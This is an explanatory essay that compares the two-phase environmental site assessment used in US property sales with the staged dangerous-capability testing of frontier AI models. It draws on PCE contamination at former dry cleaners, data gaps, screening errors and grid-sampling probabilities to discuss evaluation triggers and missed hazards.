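# Two-stage environmental site assessment as a template for the staged evaluation of frontier AI models

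## What are a two-stage site assessment and a staged model evaluation?

An environmental site assessment is an investigation of a piece of land for contamination, usually commissioned by a buyer or lender before the land changes hands. In the United States it has two stages. In Phase I, an environmental professional reads records, interviews people who know the site and walks over it, but takes no samples. In Phase II, a crew collects samples of soil, water or vapour, and a laboratory analyses them. Drilling and laboratory work make Phase II much more expensive, so buyers generally pay for it only when Phase I has given them a reason to.

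Companies that build the most capable AI models order their tests in a similar way. A developer first runs automated tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Depending on the results, specialists then carry out slower studies, sometimes in a laboratory. In both fields, the quicker first stage is a screen, and a trigger is the finding or score that sends a site or model on to the second stage. Both fields rely on the screen to catch most of the cases that matter, because few people look closely at the sites or models it doesn't flag.

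### Why buyers investigate land

Site assessment in its present form grew out of the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (known as CERCLA or Superfund), which Congress passed in 1980. The law allows the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make liable parties clean up a property, or to do the work itself and recover the cost from them. EPA's *Lender Liability and Applicability of All Appropriate Inquiries* (2023) lists the current owner and operator first among the liable parties, followed by those who owned or operated the property at the time of disposal and those who arranged for the disposal.

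This liability is strict. The preamble to EPA's 2005 rule, *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries*, explains that a person may be liable just for owning the property, without fault or negligence. Someone who bought land last year can therefore owe the cost of removing solvent that a stranger poured down a drain in 1965. According to EPA's *Superfund Landowner Liability Protections*, the prospect of liability often worried people who wanted to buy contaminated property.

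Congress softened the rule twice. In 1986 it created a defence for the "innocent landowner", a buyer who "did not know and had no reason to know" of the contamination. To show that they had no reason to know, buyers must have made "all appropriate inquiries" into the property's earlier ownership and uses by the day they acquired it. In 2002 Congress added protection for owners whose land adjoins a contaminated property and for "bona fide prospective purchasers", who, EPA notes, may buy even if they know of contamination. All three protections have other conditions, but a commercial buyer who skipped the inquiries cannot use any of them.

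The 1986 law tied the inquiries to good commercial or customary practice. A committee of ASTM International, a body that publishes technical standards, formed in 1990 to put that practice in writing and published the first Phase I standard in 1993, according to the Maryland Department of Planning's *ASTM E1527 Phase I ESA Standard* (2022). "All appropriate inquiries" and a Phase I assessment remain legally distinct, but in practice a buyer who commissions a Phase I assessment to the current ASTM standard satisfies the federal rule on inquiries.

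Because of this origin, the legal purpose of a Phase I assessment is to show that a buyer looked with reasonable care, which is a lower bar than finding whatever is in the ground. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Environmental Site Assessments* (2021), the current Phase I standard, states that the inquiry is not exhaustive and that it reduces uncertainty without eliminating it. It also holds that, past some point, more information costs more than it is worth and may delay the sale.

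### The two phases at a former dry cleaner

Suppose a developer wants to buy a corner shop and build flats on the lot. The shop sells shoes today, but a dry cleaner occupied it from the 1960s to the 1980s. EPA (2025) includes old dry cleaners, petrol stations and factories among its typical examples of brownfields, which are properties where known or suspected contamination makes redevelopment harder.

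Most US dry cleaners have cleaned clothes with perchloroethene (PCE), a chlorinated solvent, since the 1960s. *A Citizen's Guide to Drycleaner Cleanup* (2015), by the State Coalition for Remediation of Drycleaners, a group of state cleanup programmes, explains that escaped PCE sinks through the soil and into the groundwater because it is denser than water. The contamination there can last for tens to hundreds of years. Vapour also rises through the soil and enters buildings through cracks in the floor. People often cannot smell or taste the solvent, and small amounts can be harmful.

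Such a site is not unusual. An older paper by members of the State Coalition for Remediation of Drycleaners cites a 2001 estimate that 75% of active US dry-cleaning facilities were contaminated. One former dry cleaner in Portland, Oregon, operated from 1950 to 1986. The city investigated PCE in the site's soil and soil vapour in 1996, and a report for Oregon DEQ (2025), the state's environmental agency, describes further air and vapour sampling in July 2025, 39 years after the business closed.

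In a Phase I assessment of the corner shop, the environmental professional would consult old street directories, fire insurance maps, aerial photographs and government databases, talk to owners and neighbours, and inspect the building to identify any recognized environmental condition (REC). ASTM defines a REC as the presence of hazardous substances or petroleum products due to a release, their likely presence due to a release or likely release, or their presence under conditions that pose a material threat of a future release. A 1972 street directory that lists a dry cleaner at the address could well be enough to meet the second criterion, even if the shop shows no sign of contamination today. If the back room is locked and nobody can produce a key, the assessor has a data gap, meaning required information that the assessor could not get despite good-faith efforts. If a Phase I assessment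 finds little or no evidence of contamination, the next step is often to go ahead with the project, according to EPA's *Assessing Brownfield Sites* (2024). If it finds a REC, EPA recommends Phase II.

The Phase II assessor starts from a conceptual site model, a working account of where contamination came from, how it moves and whom it could reach. At the shop, the model might be that solvent leaked around the cleaning machine and from the sewer pipe, sank to the groundwater, and now gives off vapour that would reach the ground-floor flats. The crew uses this model to decide where to drill and what to ask the laboratory to measure. One round of samples may not be enough, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Environmental Site Assessments* (2019), which covers Phase II, provides for further rounds until the data suffice. The client may also stop early or settle for a narrower question, but the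 report must then disclose the shortfall. Phase II gives much better evidence than Phase I, but even competent sampling can fail. The crew can drill only a limited number of holes, and contamination is often patchy, so a sample may not represent the soil a few metres away.

EPA's brownfield grants give some indication of how often the first stage leads to the second. By February 2020, they had paid for Phase I assessments at 24,036 sites and Phase II assessments at 11,745, or about 49 Phase II sites for every 100 Phase I sites. The two totals do not show how many sites went through both stages with grant money. Communities also already had questions about these properties, so the proportion for ordinary commercial sales could be quite different.

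### What developers test for in a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer cannot infer its hazards from its intended use, because the same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about microbiology.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing such models, reduces the assessment to two questions: which dangerous capabilities does or could the model have, and how controllable is it? Capability evaluations address the first. They test what a model can do, for example whether a chatbot can give correct information about virulence factors, the features that help a microbe cause disease, to take a case from CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*. Safety evaluations test how a model tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might put the same question about microbes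 in the guise of a school project and see whether the model still declines to answer. (Usage varies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts capability tests as one sort of safety evaluation, whereas the narrower sense applies throughout what follows.)

Whether a dry cleaner's has a drum of solvent is a separate question from whether the drum leaks, just as a model's capability is separate from its propensity to use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both questions as necessary for models, since the likelihood of harm depends on both capability and propensity. It also describes the science of measuring either one as nascent.

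A capability evaluation needs a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous capability at which the developer says it will add safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or stronger filters on its answers. Developers publish these thresholds in company policies, an idea that the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2023. The first company piloted such a policy that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A threshold is somewhat like a cleanup standard for soil, with the considerable difference that the developer usually writes its own.

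Not every test is worth running on every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, observes that evaluations vary greatly in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they provide. One common type of assessment in its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) compares a new model with models that the developer has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a predecessor, the developer can infer something about its relative risk. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, explicitly starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and leaves the thresholds for hazardous capabilities for later. Of the AI documents mentioned so far, this template comes closest to the logic of Phase I.

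All of these tests depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies the assumption that a model probably lacks a dangerous capability if evaluators cannot get it to perform well on "proxy tasks" that stand in for a real harm. That inference depends on good elicitation, because a model may fail for lack of a web browser or a second attempt rather than because the task is beyond it. For this reason, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing, treats test results as an estimate of a lower bound on what AI systems can do.

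What evaluators find also depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a released model can hide the full extent of its abilities, and that evaluators learn more from a version that does not refuse requests. It also finds that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A soil crew short of time may similarly drill in the wrong place. Model evaluators have a further difficulty, because the wording of a request can change the result of a model test, while it has no effect on the solvent content of a soil sample.

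### Misses and false alarms

A screen can miss a hazard or flag something harmless. The table gives invented counts for 200 properties, 40 of which are contaminated.

| Phase I result | Contaminated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for sampling | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Cleared | 8 | 136 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that a test flags, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. The miss rate is the share that it fails to flag, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. The two always add up to 100%. A false alarm is a flag where there is no hazard, and the table has 24 of them. A false alarm doesn't necessarily mean the assessor made a mistake, because a REC requires only that contamination be likely. The test misses eight hazards, but the buyers together pay for 56 Phase II assessments instead of 200.

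The miss rate is easy to confuse with the chance that a cleared property is contaminated after all, which is 8 out of 144, or about 6%. A buyer with a clean report would want to know this second figure, which depends heavily on how common contamination was among the properties screened. Suppose that 120 of the 200 properties had been contaminated, as might happen with a batch of old dry cleaners, and that the screen performed as well as before. It would miss 24 contaminated properties and clear 68 clean ones. The miss rate would still be 20%, but about a quarter of the clean reports would be wrong.

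For models, the corresponding errors are missing a dangerous capability and overestimating one, which Charnock and colleagues call false negatives and false positives. In practice, nobody sees the whole table. If only flagged cases get the costly test, the eight missed properties can't be distinguished from the 136 clean ones, and the miss rate remains unknown. Giving the costly test to a random selection of cleared cases, called an audit sample, makes it possible to estimate that rate. Even then, the "contaminated" column would be an approximation, because Phase II sampling can miss solvent and a thorough model evaluation can still underestimate what the model can do.

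### The comparison with models

Nobody appears to have compared two-phase site assessment with the staged testing of AI models in print, though writers on AI have borrowed from related parts of environmental policy. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, offer public agencies a framework for automated decision systems that resembles an environmental impact assessment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses the history of environmental impact statements to argue that developers' documentation of AI has the weaknesses of those statements without their strengths. But an impact statement forecasts how a planned project will affect its surroundings, whereas a site assessment investigates what is already in the ground. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* draws on the Superfund liability law, but to address who should pay for the harm that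 AI does.

Some parts of the site procedure seem at first sight to carry over to models, including a written trigger for the costly second stage, a duty to record data gaps, and an expiry date on a clean result. Whether the records review carries over is much less certain. Phase I works at the corner shop because a street directory lists a dry cleaner that used to be there, and because decades of experience with other dry cleaners allow the assessor to judge what that entry probably means. A newly trained model has no history of past use, and evaluators have far fewer earlier models to learn from.

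## What happens in a Phase I assessment, and what sends a site to sampling?

Much of a Phase I assessment is desk work, and federal regulations set out what it must cover. *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* (eCFR, 2005, with amendments to July 2026) puts an environmental professional in charge. That person can qualify with a relevant licence and three years of full-time experience, a science or engineering degree and five years, or ten years of experience alone. The current edition of the ASTM standard that satisfies the rule is E1527-21.

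The rule does not set an order for the work. While EPA was drafting it, some commenters asked for a checklist so that they would know when they could stop. EPA refused because an assessor who only works through a list may overlook the value of a piece of information, or spend time looking for documents that add nothing. Still, it makes sense to begin with the records, because they can help the assessor decide what to look for at the site and whom to ask about it.

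### Records of the property and its neighbours

For the property itself, the assessor searches government records for reported spills, earlier investigations, permits for storage tanks or waste, and legal restrictions on the use of the land. A database will do if it contains the same information as the official files. Because groundwater can carry contamination across a boundary, the rule also sets minimum search distances for records about the surrounding land. These are the main ones:

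| Type of record | Minimum search distance |
|---|---|
| Sites on the national Superfund priority list; hazardous-waste facilities subject to required cleanup | 1 mile |
| Sites in state cleanup programmes; leaking underground tanks; landfills | Half a mile |
| Registered producers of hazardous waste; registered storage tanks | Adjoining properties |

EPA set the distances using its best judgement of how far contamination from other sites is likely to spread. Assessors may change them if they document their reasons, such as groundwater flowing away from the property. The search for waste producers is so narrow that it would exclude a working dry cleaner two doors away from the corner shop, provided no leak had been reported there.

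Sometimes records of the surrounding land matter more than records of the property itself. *Phase I Environmental Site Assessment* (Pratt and Foerg, 2026) covers a third of an acre in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose only known uses were housing, from about 1917, and then parking. But the lot was part of a larger parcel that was most recently the city's garage. Underground tanks on that parcel had leaked, its soil and groundwater were contaminated, and old maps showed a 16,000-gallon tank right beside the lot.

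For a business that closed decades ago, historical sources may be more useful than government lists. The assessor has to trace the property back to its first building or first use, but has some discretion over how far back to go. The assessor can use old maps, photographs, directories, building department files and title documents, but none of these sources is compulsory. Several commenters wanted a chain of title, the sequence of past owners, for every property. EPA answered that any fixed list would burden buyers when a listed document was hard to get.

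Old maps can be specific enough to guide sampling. At a property in White River Junction, Vermont, Bowes Environmental (2021) found a 1964 fire insurance map that marked "Cleaner" and "Solvent Tank" on the lot next door, and recommended sampling the soil gas along that side of the property. At the corner shop, an assessor who found the dry cleaner in the 1972 directory would check earlier and later editions to find out when it opened and closed, then look for a plan of the building.

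The rule also requires a search for environmental cleanup liens, which are claims on a property for money that an agency or another party has spent on cleanup. A lien is good evidence that somebody has already found contamination, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the site is clean, partly because EPA can record a lien after the sale if it is cleaning up the site at the time. The buyer or a lawyer may do this search instead of the assessor.

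### Interviews, the visit and the buyer's own knowledge

The assessor must interview the current owner and occupant and, where the inquiry requires it, past owners, managers or employees. EPA pointed out that Congress had listed interviews among the requirements and that owners and occupants may know things nobody wrote down. It was responding to commenters who objected that such people are hard to find and may be unreliable. A retired employee of the cleaner might remember where the machine stood and where the staff emptied the waste solvent, even if the shoe seller at the corner shop knows nothing about the 1970s. If a property is abandoned and shows signs of unauthorised use or open access, the assessor must interview at least one neighbour.

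EPA says the site visit may be the most important part of the inquiry. The assessor inspects every area where people may have used, stored or disposed of hazardous substances, and views the adjoining land from the property line or a public road. In *Foster v. United States*, a 1996 case that EPA cites, the buyers had relied on cursory inspections even though the soil was visibly stained with oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. At the corner shop, an assessor would look for floor drains, patched concrete and old pipes.

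A visit can also be incomplete, as in Ann Arbor, where snow covered part of the site Pratt and Foerg were inspecting. The rule requires assessors to note such limits. In unusual circumstances it also lets them inspect a site from outside, though a seller's refusal to grant access is not enough by itself. Some commenters called this exception broad and predicted that contaminated land would change hands without an inspection. EPA replied that assessors must first make good-faith efforts to get in, document why they failed, and still view the property from the nearest accessible point or by another method such as aerial photography.

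Buyers must also take account of any specialised knowledge they have, and courts have held experienced buyers to this duty. The court in *Foster* rejected an innocent-landowner claim partly because the plaintiff was a partner in at least 15 commercial property partnerships. Both buyer and assessor must consider what people in the area commonly know. Another court ruled against owners who claimed innocent-landowner status but, among other omissions, had not telephoned city officials to ask about the property.

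Finally, the buyer compares the price with the value the land would have if it were clean. Suppose similar lots nearby sell for $900,000 and the owner of the corner shop is asking $600,000. The buyer has to consider whether contamination explains the difference. The rule requires only a general comparison, not a formal appraisal, which addresses commenters' complaint that fair market value is hard to establish. Buyers are also allowed to withhold the price from the assessor, as some commenters had wanted. The assessor may therefore lack a clue that the buyer has, and should record this as a data gap if it impairs their judgement.

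### From evidence to a written finding

The assessor then decides whether the evidence amounts to a REC. ASTM's definition covers substances that are present after a release, which laboratory results from an earlier investigation could show. It also covers substances that are only likely to be present, as at the corner shop, and substances kept in conditions that threaten a future release, such as solvent in a corroding drum.

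Much depends on how the standard defines "likely". *Why You Should Pay Attention to the Revised, Broadened ASTM Standard*, an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, quotes the definition: something "neither certain nor proved" that a reasonable observer could expect or believe. The assessor can base this on logic, experience or available evidence, as stated in the report. The 2013 edition referred to "conditions indicative of a release", such as stained ground or dying vegetation. The 2021 edition replaced that wording with "likely release", which Foley & Lardner considers broader. The firm also accepts that consultants may reasonably disagree.

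There is less disagreement about dry cleaners. According to the New York Real Estate Journal, a consultant will "invariably" list a present or former dry cleaner as a REC unless official records show a past problem that someone has already dealt with. The journal's reason is that a Phase I assessment can rarely establish whether the cleaner leaked. The finding is therefore based mainly on what is known about dry cleaners in general, and provides little information about the individual shop. This practice will produce some false alarms, but it is defensible if roughly three-quarters of dry cleaners are contaminated, as the 2001 estimate for active ones suggested.

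Assessors use separate categories for contamination that has already been addressed. A controlled REC is contamination that remains under restrictions the regulator has accepted. ERIS (2021), a supplier of environmental records, stresses that a half-finished cleanup does not qualify as a controlled REC, because the regulator must be satisfied and the controls must be in place. A historical REC is a past release that has been cleaned up well enough for any use of the land, without restrictions.

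The Phase I assessment of a former concrete plant in Renton, Washington, identified both a historical REC and a controlled REC, according to *Phase II Environmental Site Assessment* (Brewster and Hartley, 2025). In 1988 the city had discovered PCE in its supply wells and traced it to settling ponds on the site. This release counted as a historical REC because, after the cleanup, concentrations in the groundwater met the state's current level for unrestricted use. Arsenic and highly alkaline soil and groundwater remained from the concrete works. These counted as a controlled REC because the state had closed the case on condition that owners complied with a recorded covenant.

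A *de minimis* condition is a minor one that does not count as a REC, such as a few drops of oil under a parked car. The federal rule excuses assessors from listing quantities too small to pose a general threat to health or the environment. The 2021 edition came with a flow chart and extra examples to help assessors classify RECs more consistently, according to a member of the ASTM task group writing for Farallon Consulting.

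The report must then put all this in writing. An EPA fact sheet from 2023 lists the minimum contents: an opinion on whether there are signs of a release, any significant data gaps, and the assessor's qualifications and signed declaration. If the assessor has an opinion about further investigation, that goes in too. For the corner shop, the central passage might read:

> City directories list a dry cleaner at this address from 1963 to 1984. We found no record of a release and no earlier sampling. Dry cleaners of that period commonly used PCE. In our opinion, PCE is likely present in soil and groundwater because of a likely release, and this is a REC. Despite repeated requests, we could not enter the back room, where a neighbour remembers seeing the cleaning machine. We consider this a significant data gap because drains or stains in that room could indicate where solvent escaped. We recommend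 sampling.

### Who decides whether to sample

The assessor gives an opinion and may recommend Phase II, but the client decides whether to sample. The federal rule doesn't require sampling even when the assessor finds a recognized environmental condition. The buyer can pay for sampling, ask for a lower price, drop the purchase or buy the site without sampling. A lender can make sampling a condition of the loan.

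The assessment of a dry cleaner in Enumclaw, Washington, shows how a Phase I finding can lead to sampling. According to the Riley Group's *Preliminary Phase II Subsurface Investigation* (2013), the firm completed a Phase I assessment in August 2013, under an earlier edition of the standard, for the estate of Maxine DeLauro. The only REC was the dry-cleaning business itself, which had operated there since 1969 and posed a "potential threat" to the soil and shallow groundwater. The firm proposed sampling to the estate on 16 September, the estate's representative authorised it on 20 September, and a crew drilled on 9 October. The groundwater contained up to 1,300 micrograms of PCE per litre, against a state cleanup level of 5. The scope set by the client excluded sampling inside the building or beyond the property.

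A data gap can also lead to sampling. At the Renton site, earlier investigators had drilled only two borings and taken two surface samples around three former ponds and a settling basin. The Phase I assessors judged this too little for ponds of that size and recorded a significant data gap. The city, which was considering buying the land, asked for a Phase II assessment, and one of the new borings contained gasoline-range petroleum at about twice the state cleanup level. But in Ann Arbor, Pratt and Foerg didn't consider the snow cover or the lack of information about how the old house was heated significant. They could reach a conclusion despite these gaps, partly because sampling in 2024 had already found contamination on the lot.

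The client can decline sampling, but a REC may still change its legal position. The REC may give the buyer reason to know of contamination, which rules out the innocent-landowner defence. The buyer may still qualify for the protection for bona fide prospective purchasers, but its duties after the sale include taking reasonable steps to stop continuing releases and limit people's exposure. One reason EPA gives for sampling is that it can help such a buyer find out what those steps would involve.

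### The dispute over data gaps

Commenters objected to EPA's treatment of data gaps for opposite reasons. Some feared that an inquiry with acknowledged gaps might never count as complete, so a careful buyer could lose protection. Others saw a loophole in letting an inquiry count as complete despite a gap, because an owner could claim protection after an inquiry that had failed to find a release.

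EPA kept the provision. It told the first group that assessors need to report only gaps that affect their ability to identify a release. Assessors need not report a missing 1950 directory if an aerial photograph shows that the lot was an empty field. EPA told the second group that they may have misunderstood the law, because the inquiry is only one condition of protection. A buyer who misses a release still has all the duties of an owner after the sale.

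This is a good answer to the complaint that owners could escape their duties, but a weaker one to the worry that contamination will stay in the ground. EPA says the duty to take reasonable steps applies once someone has identified the release. If the new owner of the corner shop never samples under the back room, the duty may have no practical effect for years, while vapour rises into the flats.

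Under the rule, sampling and analysis "may be conducted" to fill a data gap. A few commenters wanted EPA to make sampling compulsory, but commenters "overwhelmingly agreed" that it should not, and EPA left it optional. It warned that a court could still find that a particular buyer should have sampled. In *United States v. Domenic Lombardi Realty* (2003), the buyer knew that the land had been a car scrapyard but had not done even a minimal assessment. The court accepted an expert's view that the circumstances called for a Phase II assessment, and refused the innocent-landowner defence.

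### When an assessor may stop

Under ASTM's standard, the appropriate amount of inquiry depends on the type of property, the buyer's expertise and risk tolerance, the intended use the buyer has disclosed, and what the assessor learns along the way. The standard gives no formula for when further information costs more than it is worth. The federal rule similarly limits the inquiry to information that is publicly available, obtainable within reasonable time and cost, and practicable to review.

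At the corner shop, spending another week looking for former employees would probably not be worthwhile, because the directory is already enough to establish the REC and the assessor would recommend sampling whether or not any were found. If the directories for the 1960s and 1970s were missing, the same week might well be worth paying for. The standard describes a balance mainly between the cost and delay to a transaction and the reduction of uncertainty. The future residents of the flats have no say in that balance, though the inquiry should be more careful when the buyer plans to build homes than when the plan is for a car park.

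The standard also states that an assessment should be judged by what was reasonable at the time, and that it is not inadequate merely because a later one found something. Courts need not take the same view, and EPA notes that they ultimately decide whether a buyer's inquiries met the rule.

These principles come from the 2021 edition, which ASTM does not appear to have replaced. ASTM International's list of current standards, *Subcommittee E50.02 on Real Estate Assessment and Management*, shows that edition, and the federal rule still named it in July 2026. SCS Engineers' *E1527 Standard* (2025) reports that the standard usually changes every five to seven years and that work on the next revision would start in January 2026. A new edition may take time to gain legal force. ASTM published the current one in November 2021, but EPA did not amend the rule to recognise it until December 2022,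 and buyers could keep using the 2013 edition until February 2024.

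## What does Phase II sampling establish, and what can it still miss?

The Phase I report on the corner shop ends with an opinion that solvent is probably in the ground. Phase II tests that opinion with measurements. The current ASTM standard for Phase II, E1903-19, is voluntary and based on the scientific method. The assessor forms a hypothesis about the site, collects data that could refute it, and revises it if they do.

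### From a question to laboratory results

The client and the assessor first agree on a question and write it down, along with any limits on money, time or rounds of sampling. The assessor's pay must not depend on the answer. At the corner shop, a few samples near the old machine might be enough to show that PCE had escaped. The crew would need many more to find out how much soil a builder would have to remove, because it would have to locate the edges of the contamination.

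The assessor then chooses the areas to investigate. The RECs from Phase I are the natural starting point, but the assessor may leave one out or add an area not flagged in Phase I. The assessor must also consider any data gaps, such as the locked back room.

For each area, the assessor develops the conceptual site model, including the point where a substance first entered the soil or water. ASTM generally expects concentrations to stay highest there. The Connecticut Department of Environmental Protection's *Site Characterization Guidance Document* (2007) lists likely points of entry for common sources, such as the cracks, joints and pipe bends under a floor drain.

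Contamination also moves, so the crew has to choose the right depth as well as the right spot. Sinking solvent may pass through a narrow column of soil that a boring can easily miss, then spread sideways where it meets a different layer. Solvent near the surface may have evaporated, leaving traces only further down. Groundwater samples can help because each one reflects a much larger zone than a soil sample. Finding solvent in groundwater is good evidence of a release nearby, but weaker evidence of where it happened.

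A first round at the corner shop might look like this:

| Sample | Location | What the result would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Soil, at several depths | Beside the old machine and along the sewer pipe | Whether solvent escaped at the suspected points |
| Groundwater | On the side of the building towards which groundwater flows | Whether a release reached the water |
| Soil vapour | Where the ground-floor flats will stand | Whether vapour could enter people's homes |

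The assessor usually compares the results with screening levels, the concentrations regulators use to decide whether a site needs a closer look. ASTM sets no levels of its own, and the right comparison depends on the question Phase II is meant to answer. The Connecticut Department of Environmental Protection wants Phase II to establish whether a release has occurred, so it counts any concentration the laboratory can reliably report as a release, unless the substance is natural or part of the local background. Under that rule, 2 micrograms of PCE per litre of groundwater would generally count as a release, although it is below the cleanup level of 5 micrograms per litre that applied to the dry cleaner in Enumclaw.

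The assessor also checks the results against the conceptual site model. Suppose the soil beside the machine is clean but the groundwater contains PCE. The solvent may have leaked from the sewer pipe instead, or flowed in from a neighbour's land. A new well where groundwater enters the site would help distinguish between these explanations. If no model fits the data, the client and assessor discuss whether to sample again.

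ASTM's rule for revised models is rather lenient. An assessor whose first model fails may treat a revised one as validated if it is consistent with the data already collected and sufficient to answer the question. But a model adjusted to fit existing results has not yet been tested against new ones. Connecticut is stricter in its third phase, which maps the full extent of a release. If the data support more than one model at that stage, the assessor has a significant data gap.

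### Aimed samples and grids

The plan for the corner shop uses judgmental sampling, in which an expert picks the locations. The alternative is probability-based sampling, which involves random selection. The crew might choose every location at random, or pick a random starting point and drill on a regular grid from there.

EPA's *Guidance on Choosing a Sampling Design for Environmental Data Collection* (2002) describes judgmental sampling as quick, cheap and potentially very efficient when the expert knows the site. For a first look at buried soil, EPA recommends two or three borings where the expert expects the worst contamination, with further investigation if the average concentration in any one boring exceeds the screening level. But nobody can calculate a confidence level for the whole site from borings placed this way. If three borings are clean, the conclusion that the rest of the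 site is clean depends on the expert having chosen the right places to drill.

Expert judgment about where to sample can be wrong. In one of EPA's examples, a county enforcement officer sampled a creek wherever the sediment looked dark, assuming that dark sediment was contaminated. Investigators later sampled without regard to colour. Within an area the size of a desktop, they found concentrations ranging from undetectable up to the officer's own results, so colour had not been a useful guide to where to sample.

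Assessors can combine the two approaches. At an abandoned textile mill, another example in EPA's guidance, a former employee reliably described how the factory had disposed of its waste. Investigators took one soil sample beneath each joint of a 30-metre drain pipe, where leaks were most likely. The pipe emptied into a leach field, an area where waste liquid soaks into the ground. They had no comparable reason to favor any part of the field, so they sampled it on a grid.

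*Detecting Hot Spots*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommends a similar order. The crew first samples the places most likely to be contaminated, then lays out a sampling grid if those places are clean.

### The chance of missing a buried hot spot

An advantage of grid sampling is that an assessor can calculate how often it would miss a hot spot, a small area of high contamination. The method comes from mineral prospecting. *Accounting for False Negatives in Hotspot Detection* (Sego and Wilson, 2007) explains the geometry, which is simple for a circular hot spot and a square grid.

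Take one square of the grid, with a boring at each corner and sides of length G. Draw a circle around each boring with the same radius, L, as the hot spot. A boring hits the hot spot whenever the centre of the hot spot lies inside one of these circles. If L is no more than half of G, the circles do not overlap, and the four quarter-circles inside the square add up to one whole circle. If the hot spot is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of a hit is therefore the area of the circle divided by the area of the square:

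P(hit) = πL² / G²

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Detecting Hot Spots Using Point-Net (Grid) Search Patterns* (2022) gives the same rule. Suppose a hot spot 10 metres across lies somewhere under a one-hectare field measuring 100 metres by 100 metres. A grid with 20-metre spacing requires 25 borings. The chance that any of them hits the hot spot is π × 5² / 20², or about 20%.

The worst case is a hot spot centred in the middle of a square, G/√2 from each corner. To be certain of a hit, the crew needs G to be at most 5 × √2, or about 7.1 metres. Each boring then covers 50 square metres, so the hectare needs about 200 borings. The table gives the chance of a hit for several grids and for the same number of borings at random locations, ignoring the edges of the field.

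| Grid spacing | Borings | Chance of a hit, grid | Chance of a hit, random locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 25 | 20% | 18% |
| 14.1 m | 50 | 39% | 33% |
| 10 m | 100 | 79% | 55% |
| 8.2 m | 150 | 96% | 69% |
| 7.1 m | 200 | 100% | 79% |

The grid does better because random borings sometimes fall close together and leave wide gaps elsewhere. With only 25 borings the difference is small, since either pattern leaves most of the field unexamined. Arranging the grid in equilateral triangles instead of squares would reduce the number of borings needed to guarantee a hit to about 154.

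The size of the hot spot matters even more. Halving its radius cuts the chance of a hit to a quarter, so 25 borings would find a hot spot 5 metres across only about 5% of the time. At the corner shop, solvent might have soaked into a patch of soil just 2 metres across. If the lot covers 500 square metres, a grid of five borings would have about a 3% chance of hitting that patch, and guaranteeing a hit would take about 250 borings. On an ordinary budget, a grid is therefore of little use for finding a small leak on a small lot, and the crew has to use the conceptual site model to decide where to drill.

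These figures assume that a boring that hits the hot spot always detects it. Sego and Wilson extended the method to cases where a sample from contaminated ground comes back clean. If that happened one time in ten, the chance of detection would fall from 20% to about 18% with 25 borings, and from 100% to about 95% with 200. The loss with 200 borings is less than one in ten because two borings would hit many of the hot spots, and the second might detect what the first missed.

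A clean result from a sampling grid is evidence only that there are no hot spots above a certain size, and that evidence is stronger when the crew sampled more thoroughly. A low score on a model evaluation is likewise stronger evidence when the evaluators put more effort into elicitation. Readers of a site report need to know the size of hot spot the borings could be expected to find, as well as the number of borings.

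### Right place, wrong test

Phase II sampling can miss contamination even when the crew drills straight through it. The most basic reason is that the laboratory tests only for substances on a list. Suppose a petrol station stands on former farmland, and the assessor orders tests only for petroleum compounds. The results could accurately show whether the tanks had leaked, but they would not show whether the farm had left pesticides in the soil. A reader who saw only the word "clean" might not realize that nobody had tested for pesticides.

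The list of chemicals to test for can be too short even when the assessor has identified the right business. In the ground, PCE can break down into other chemicals, including vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. ASTM therefore requires assessors to consider what the original substances may have turned into. When assessors are unsure what escaped, ASTM recommends testing for broad categories of chemicals. This helps when it's unclear which solvent a dry cleaner used, but it can't detect a substance outside the categories tested.

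Sampling can also miss contamination confined to a thin layer. Suppose a layer of soil 10 centimetres thick contains 1,000 milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram, and the screening level is 300. If the crew mixes that layer with 90 centimetres of clean soil and sends the laboratory a single sample, the result will be about 100, below the screening level. If the crew instead takes short samples with gaps in depth between them, it may miss the layer altogether. ASTM recommends continuous sampling in its hot-spot standard for this reason. Connecticut does not accept composite samples, which combine soil from several places, as evidence that no release occurred.

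Seasons and tides can also affect whether a contaminant shows up in groundwater, so a single visit to a well may miss it. The assessor could sample in both wet and dry months, but a buyer who has to complete the purchase in 30 days may be unable to wait. ASTM cautions that the data generally represent the site only at the time of sampling.

### When the conceptual site model is wrong

The most serious failure occurs when the crew perfectly carries out a plan that is wrong. Suppose the assessor of the corner shop assumes that solvent leaked from the machine and the sewer pipe, but the staff tipped their waste out of the back door. Connecticut lists the ground outside doors and windows as a likely disposal area for this reason. If the crew drills only around the machine and along the pipe, every sample might be clean. Taking more samples in the same places would make the report look more thorough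 without making its conclusion more reliable.

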